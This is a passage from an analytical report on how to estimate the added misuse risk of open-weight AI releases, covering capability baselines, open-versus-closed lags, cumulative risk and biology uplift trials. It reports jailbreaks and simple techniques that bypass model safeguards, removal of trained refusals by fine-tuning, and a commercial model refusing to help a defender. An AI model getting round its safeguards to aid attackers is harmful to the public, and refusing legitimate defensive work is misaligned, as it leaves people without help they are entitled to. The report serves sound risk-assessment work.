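Because its weights are open, anyone can also retest gpt-oss later with better tools and more data, and compare the result with what OpenAI found in 2025. Closed models do not allow this check. A much higher score would show that the original test had missed something or that methods had since improved. Both are equally bad for the people at risk, because the old weights are still in circulation and attackers can use the new methods on them. A value of s therefore applies to a stated attacker and period, and it is likely to fall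 as the period lengthens.

Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A high score after fine-tuning is strong evidence because an attacker could produce the capability as the tester did. A low score is weaker evidence, and how much it counts depends on how hard the tester tried. Also in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An estimate of harm prevented should use a range for s, with separate ranges for biology and cybersecurity and for each type of attacker.

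## Comparing the model with what attackers can already use

A capability that testers find in a new model adds risk only if attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. Testers compare the model with existing tools to estimate two terms of the formula: p, the chance that the model gives attackers something they lack, and t, the time until a substitute appears. Both estimates depend on what the testers treat as already available.

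### Choosing the baseline

A tester can compare a new model with the internet alone, with existing open models as released, with those same models after equal fine-tuning, or with closed models. For closed models it also matters whether the safeguards are on, because a developer can switch them off for a test and an attacker can't. Suppose a test of hacking skill runs from 0 to 100, and a new open-weight model scores 60 after worst-case fine-tuning. These hypothetical scores show how the answer changes with the baseline:

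| What the new model is compared with | Score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 20 | 40 |
| Best existing open model, as released | 40 | 20 |
| The same open model after equal fine-tuning | 50 | 10 |
| Best closed model, as an attacker can use it | 35 | 25 |
| Best closed model with its safeguards switched off | 75 | None |

An attacker will usually pick the best tool within reach, so the gain that matters is

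gain = score of the new model − highest score among the tools the attacker can actually use

Here the best tool attackers can already use is the fine-tuned open model, and the new model's gain over it is 10 points. If the developer fine-tuned only its own model, it would overstate the gain as 20 points. It would report no gain if it treated the closed model as freely usable, because it would be comparing its model with a version that no attacker can get.

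The internet baseline measures the whole effect of having an AI model, so it overstates what one more release adds when people already have others. Testers can also underestimate what a release adds if they assume that public information is as good as practical help. For example, Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the update reaches users. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had used these fixes to create working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that were not public. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

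In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the error of comparing a fine-tuned model with unmodified rivals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* gives an idea of how large this error can be. It tested the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that dangerous capabilities rose substantially after modification, and rose more in larger models. The error is therefore likely to be worst when the rivals are large. Fine-tuning every rival in the same way is expensive, but a tester can limit the work to the one or two strongest. If someone has already published an uncensored version of a rival, testing that version is cheap and shows the minimum capability that attackers already have.

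A score per attempt also leaves out price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model. A new model that scores the same as an existing one but costs far less to run can therefore still add risk, at least for crimes where failed attempts go unnoticed.

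### GLM-5.2 and the models that refused

After Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI compared it with two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both harmless and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

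An attacker gets more from a somewhat weaker model that complies with requests than from a stronger one that refuses them. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos summed this up by saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 could therefore help attackers even though more capable models were already on sale.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the same model and found more refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak (wording meant to make a model ignore its safeguards). It never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is openly malicious. The two evaluations are compatible because refusal rates depend on how testers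 word their requests. An attacker can leave out the malicious purpose, so the result for tasks with no stated purpose better indicates what the model would do for an attacker.

The choice of baseline can also reverse a finding, as CAISI's results show. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. That put it ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an earlier open-weight model that solved an estimated 32 per cent, but well behind GPT-5.5, a closed model that solved 71 per cent with its outer safeguards disabled. The lead of about 7 points over DeepSeek is closer to what attackers gained, but it is uncertain because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks and did not remove the trained refusals from either open model.

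Attackers can also get some help from closed models. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it. Closed models are therefore more useful to someone who needs one answer and can wait for a jailbreak that works than to someone running a long campaign, who has to keep finding new ones and risks losing the account each time.

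Safeguards also differ between developers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, and better techniques might still work on Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

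A tester should therefore measure closed models twice. The first test, with safeguards off, shows what the technology can do. The second, run as a paying customer with a few jailbreaks, provides the only score that belongs in the baseline of what attackers can already use.

Closed models also refuse to help some defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was fighting off an attacker in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help and the company used GLM-5.2 instead. An open release can therefore help defenders in ways that a capability ranking also wouldn't show.

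### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines used existing open-weight models as its main baseline for Inkling and Inkling-Small because neither was among the most capable models available. Its own tests measured what the two models knew about offensive hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tested for general misuse, including in tasks where the models used tools, and ran its multilingual refusal test. It found all these results in line with those of other open-weight models.

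The company said it was "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability, so it also looked at ease of use. Ease of use can matter even when models score the same. Someone who can't describe a technical problem in words may get further with a model that accepts a photograph of it. A model that runs on a home computer also reaches people who could not run a larger one. The substitutes those people already have lag behind the frontier, which models small enough for consumer hardware match within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. The baseline should therefore include only models that the attacker could run.

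Using other open models as the baseline was reasonable. Inkling would have looked harmless next to closed models because some of them were stronger, and a comparison with the internet would have attributed to it risks that earlier open models had already created. But being in line with other open models is evidence only that p is low, not that the level they share is acceptable.

Many open releases are in the same position. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 each scored below an open-weight model that was already available. The margins of error are several points wide, and the index doesn't measure dangerous skills directly. Still, these scores suggest that p is well below one for a typical release and that most of the risk comes from the few releases that are more capable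 than any earlier open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models indicates when a capability that now exists only behind safeguards is likely to become available without them. Three organisations have published recent estimates:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
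| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and identified the open-weight model with the highest index score so far. It then found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that one, and counted the days since. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose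 from four months to six.

CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks, then looks for an earlier American model with about the same θ. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. GLM-5.2 had about the same general capability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about the same cyber capability as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

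AISI directly compared the models' success rates on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from work that a technically minded novice could do to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Kimi K3 later attempted, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

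*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) provides the most recent figure, using a version of the Epoch index restricted to cybersecurity. The top open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3, reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), suggest a shorter lag in one skill, building exploits. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks taken from other open-source software, the scores were 4 and 6 per cent. Differences this small could easily be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five months before it published the comparison. An open model can therefore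 be half a year behind on a broad cyber index but closer on the skill an attacker most wants.

None of these lags can be used directly as t. CAISI and AISI measure what closed models can do, and CAISI switched off the models' outer safeguards to do so. A four-month lag means that open models reach a closed model's ability four months later, but attackers may not have had that ability in the meantime.

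### Why a general lag may not hold for dangerous skills

Much of the evidence on general capability comes from tests that the best models have nearly mastered, so similar scores can hide large differences between models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on the hardest part of the GPQA science questions and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93, but on ExploitBench they scored 21 and 57.

Public benchmarks can also make open models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. CAISI's software results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public set of programming problems and by 19 points on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. The two tests have different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.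 Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, which would also make the lag it measures shorter than the real one.

A single score can hide a missing skill. The security company Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but in its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to complete the attack. CAISI's method has the same weakness because it gives each model one number for all cyber tasks, and two models with the same number may fail at different tasks.

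The missing skill can also arrive suddenly. In Irregular's later tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.AI had announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Closed models have made similar jumps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A lag in months describes steady progress well but can mislead just after a jump, when a small difference in release date may separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. AISI warned in July that its own estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

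The error can also go in either direction. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than in general capability, while Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's cyber lag is longer than its general estimate from the spring. Developers can affect this by training a model heavily on security work or by filtering biology out of its training data.

The evidence for biology is much thinner. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind is the nearest equivalent to the cyber estimates. CAISI's biology test of the same model measured how often it answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI tested only cybersecurity and said its results could not support conclusions about anything else. An estimate of harm prevented should therefore use a much wider range of t for biology than for hacking.

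### How soon one open model matches another

For an open-weight release, t usually runs from the date the weights would have come out to the date another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was passed on the Epoch index by DeepSeek-V3.2 about four months after its release in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed DeepSeek-V3.2 eight weeks later. Kimi K2.6 passed K2.5 after another twelve weeks, but this is weaker evidence of a substitute because both are Moonshot models, and a company that had withheld one model for safety reasons might well withhold its successor. These intervals run until a later model scored higher, but an attacker needs only a model about as good, which may arrive earlier. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came within a quarter of a point of Qwen3 almost four weeks before DeepSeek-V3.2 passed it.

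Intervals in cybersecurity were shorter in the summer of 2026, when the lead among open-weight models changed hands after about six weeks and again after about a month. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July, and did better in the joint British and American tests. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench against 24 for GLM-5.2, and on average it got six steps further through The Last Ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and in September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

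A model can outperform another on average without replacing it or reaching the level of capability that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage of an exploit, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 was a good substitute for GLM-5.2, but an attacker who needed complete exploits still had little reason to use either.

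GLM-5.3 appears to have changed that, so it is the best recent example of a release with a high p. Its t is also longer, at least two months. At the end of October, two months after Z.AI's planned release date for the weights, its result was still the strongest Irregular had recorded from an openly available model.

For ordinary releases at the open frontier, these cases support a t of roughly one to four months, or 0.08 to 0.33 years in the formula. A release that jumps well ahead of earlier open models needs a longer range, starting at two months. The upper end is uncertain, but five to seven months is a sensible trial value because open models have recently taken that long to match what closed developers could already do. In either case, the substitute must match the specific skill that made the first model dangerous, after equal fine-tuning and at a price the attacker can pay.

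### Small increases that add up

Comparing each model with the latest ones has a cumulative problem. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability, and developers have agreed that an increase of up to 5 points is marginal. Ten releases follow, a month apart, and each scores 3 points more than the last. Every one passes:

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
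|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 68 | 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 80 | 3 | 30 |

After ten months the level has risen by 30 points, although no developer has decided on a release that raised it by more than 3. If the releases come from several companies, each can truthfully say it added almost nothing.

Small steps can also add up to large changes in what attackers achieve. On CAISI's scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so ten releases that each added 40 points would together have that effect. If the starting model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, the first release would raise the success rate to about 6 per cent, and the tenth would bring it to about 34 per cent.

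The same problem affects estimates of harm prevented. Suppose that harm rises in proportion to the score, and that one extra point of capability for one month counts as one point-month. If any one developer in the series had held back its model, the next model would still have come out a month later, so each release adds 3 point-months and the ten separate estimates add up to 30. Compared with a world in which none of the ten had come out, the extra capability is 3 points in the first month, 6 in the second and so on up to 30 in the tenth, which makes 165 point-months, more than five times the sum of the separate estimates.

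Both figures are correct. A company deciding about its own model can prevent only its 3 point-months, but the relevant figure for a government considering a rule for all ten developers is 165.

One proposed remedy is to compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. With a limit of 15 points above that level, the fifth release in the series would just pass and the sixth would fail. Open weights make this practical, because testers can still download the old models and run them again. They would also have to record the original scores, since an old model can score higher with newer tools than it could at the time. The objection is that the sixth developer alone would have to withhold its model, which is only 3 points better than one already in circulation, because the first five releases had taken up the 15 points allowed. The public would gain very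 little unless later developers also withheld theirs.

An absolute ceiling would forbid the release of any model above a set level of capability or expected harm, whatever else was available. This avoids choosing a date, but someone has to decide where to set the ceiling, and informed people disagree widely. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached that level with little public sign of harm. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it. A ceiling can also become outdated as defences improve. Thinking Machines argues of its own releases that a model held back today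 may become safer to publish later.

A shared risk budget would set a total permitted increase, such as 15 points a year, for developers to divide among themselves. This deals with the cumulative problem most directly, because each release uses up part of what remains. It requires a common test and someone with the authority to divide the allowance, and neither exists. If developers could claim shares in order of release, the budget would reward whoever published first and might encourage developers to rush their testing. A developer outside the rules could also use up the whole allowance with one release.

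## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

Test scores can show that a new model is more capable than anything attackers already have, but they don't show how many more attacks would succeed. That also depends on the people who use it. To estimate h, the harm a release adds each year, it helps to split it into quantities that researchers can study separately:

h = N × (q₁ − q₀) × D

Here N is the number of serious attempts a year, q₀ is the share that succeed with existing tools, q₁ is the share that succeed with the new model, and D is the harm one success causes. This simple version assumes that the new model doesn't change N, though N might rise if more people decide an attempt is worth making because of the model.

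Uplift is the improvement from q₀ to q₁. Researchers often give it as a ratio, but harm depends on the difference. A model that triples the success rate from 1 to 3 in 1,000 adds two successes per 1,000 attempts. One that raises it from 20 to 30 per cent adds 100, although the ratio is only 1.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

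### The design of an uplift trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial lasted eight weeks and had 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

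The participants represented untrained attackers, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study. A real attacker might work longer and take more risks.

An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups, so that any difference in results would come from the models or from chance. The control group of 76 could use the internet, but filters blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, so they were closer to what someone could get from an open-weight model. Everyone took a four-hour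 course in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

Five harmless tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received a goal but no instructions, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Unlike real attackers, they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next.

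Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Registering an outcome in advance stops researchers from measuring many things and then reporting the most striking result. After the trial ended, however, they lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They made this change before they knew which samples came from which group.

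Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers, and the assessors received both groups' samples mixed together.

### What happened in the laboratory

Only four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 1.6 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent.

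The model group did better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who stay in a trial may differ between the groups despite the random assignment.

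Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of any benefit. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. A larger share of them than of people without models completed each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, except the last stage of DNA assembly. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit rather than none.

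Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both this group and the group without access rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, belief in the models' usefulness fell in the group with access and rose in the group without it.

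### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Active Site concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. The size of effect the trial could rule out depends on its statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial could detect only a much larger relative change.

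The smallest rise that the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting follows from a standard approximation:

q₁ − q₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁)) / n]

The number 1.645 comes from testing for an improvement at the usual 5 per cent level, 0.842 comes from asking for 80 per cent power, and n is the number of people in each group. With q₀ at 0.066 and n at 76, the two sides are equal when q₁ is about 0.20. Models would have had to triple the success rate, from 6.6 to 20 per cent, before the trial was likely to notice. The same approximation gives the chance of detecting other effects:

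| True success rate with models | Chance that the trial detects the rise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 13% | 38% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 27% | 97% |

The approximation is rough when so few people succeed, but its results are close to those of Hong and colleagues, who calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

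The trial is therefore good evidence against a rise to 27 per cent but weak evidence against a rise to 13 per cent, which would still double the number of novices who succeed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that small, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Tracking how far each person gets provides more information from the same number of people, but researchers then have to assume that someone who reaches a later step is closer to finishing.

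### Bad advice and unpractised hands

The weak result has two common explanations, which lead to different expectations of later models. One is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something, in which case better written advice would help little. The other is that the models gave bad advice, which better models would correct.

In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that supports the second explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, in which participants had to work out on a computer which pieces to join and how before doing anything by hand.

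The original analysis may have understated how often people succeeded at the hands-on work. It counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, and 12 of those 56, or 21 per cent, went on to assemble the DNA. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

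The success rate with a correct plan could also be lower than 41 per cent for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If all 60 had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That figure is optimistic and covers only one of the three core tasks. The uplift also can't be calculated from the model group alone, because it depends on how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes.

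Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The 2025 models were also much worse at handling poorly worded questions, which matters because novices often don't know the right terms. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a later model would help the same people, although only a new trial could show how many more would finish.

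SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience should not be relied on for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Its designers expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it using websites and videos. But few participants completed the whole sequence, which supports the view that inexperience does offer protection, since a weapon also requires the steps at which they failed.

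### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Models from the same period helped novices far more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems with possible military or criminal uses, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison, novices with models also outscored the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no models.

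The ratio makes the gain sound larger than it was. A critique called *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The study was also less rigorous than Active Site's in some respects. Of its 57 participants, ten who had no science background did many tasks each, alternating between working with and without models. A few people found some of the questions online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early. Still, a gain of 12 percentage points would matter for h if it carried over to real attempts.

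The remaining laboratory evidence is limited. In a pilot, Los Alamos National Laboratory asked about ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a small protein. People with an AI model appeared to do somewhat better than people with only the internet, but the group was too small to establish a difference. Two studies from 2024 covered only planning. RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans that teams wrote with and without models, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave biologists and students a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

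Participants in both the Active Site and Scale AI studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the results were so different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fully fit Active Site's results. Its participants benefited most in cell culture, which is manual, and many of their attempts failed at the step of choosing DNA, which they did on a computer.

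A wrong answer in a set of separate questions loses one mark, but a wrong choice early in laboratory work can also ruin everything that follows. If a task has ten steps, each goes right 90 per cent of the time, and errors can't be corrected, the task succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark but help little in practice, and a slightly more accurate later model can help a good deal more.

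Novices also get less out of a model than it can provide. Experts write most benchmark questions, using technical language and supplying the relevant facts. As Hong and colleagues point out, a novice may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. In the Scale AI study, models alone often outscored the novices using them. Benchmark material can also be tidier than what people encounter in real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks with raw laboratory data, partly because existing tests draw on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication.

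### Trials with trained scientists

Trained biologists can recognise more of a model's errors and are closer to being able to carry out an attack, so a small amount of help could matter more to them than to a novice. The public evidence comes mostly from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of the model without trained refusals and reported these averages:

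| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. But no one in either group produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. If success means a protocol that would work, q₁ and q₀ were both zero. The sample was small, though, and 12 failures out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent. The results for the two older models also show how uncertain these averages are. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with its predecessor, perhaps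 because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four days, or because of who happened to be in each group.

Anthropic says that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out, since experts find this work difficult too. In a second trial for the same card, ten biologists with access to the model were asked to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The card doesn't describe a control group for this trial, so the result can't show how much the model helped.

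Later cards report stronger signs that models help, but the studies behind them have weaker designs. In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field, and two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. No team did the task without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

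Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and published the results in September 2026. This time it found the specialists slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only two or three teams of each kind, the change in ranking means little. Both exercises suggest that a model can make up for much of a team's lack of specialist knowledge, at least on paper.

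The company also ran a controlled chemistry trial in June, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reported significant uplift, but three people are too few to estimate q₀ reliably.

The cards differ on who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this caution, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others included them in their plans. An estimate of harm should therefore use separate values of q₀ and q₁ for novices, scientists from neighbouring fields and specialists. There are far fewer specialists, but each starts with a higher chance of success.

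All these trials concern biology or chemistry, so none provides a figure for hacking. In cybersecurity, testing the model alone comes closer to measuring uplift, because the model can run commands and carry out much of an attack without a skilled person. The tester still needs to know how often the same attackers succeed without the model. A model that breaks into a network in half its attempts helps someone who couldn't otherwise do so far more than it helps a group that already could.

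### Carrying a result over to open-weight models

Most of this evidence comes from closed models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven leading developers, and only Anthropic had reported a human trial. The other six included Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which all publish weights. An estimate for an open-weight model usually has to rely on uplift measured in a trial of closed models.

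To do this, the assessor finds an open-weight model that, with its refusals removed, matches the trial's closed models on the relevant skills, and assumes it would give the same sort of person the same help. Active Site's participants used models from 2025, the newest released in August. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, open equivalents should have been available by the middle of 2026. The evidence on that lag in biology is weak, so the actual date could be quite different.

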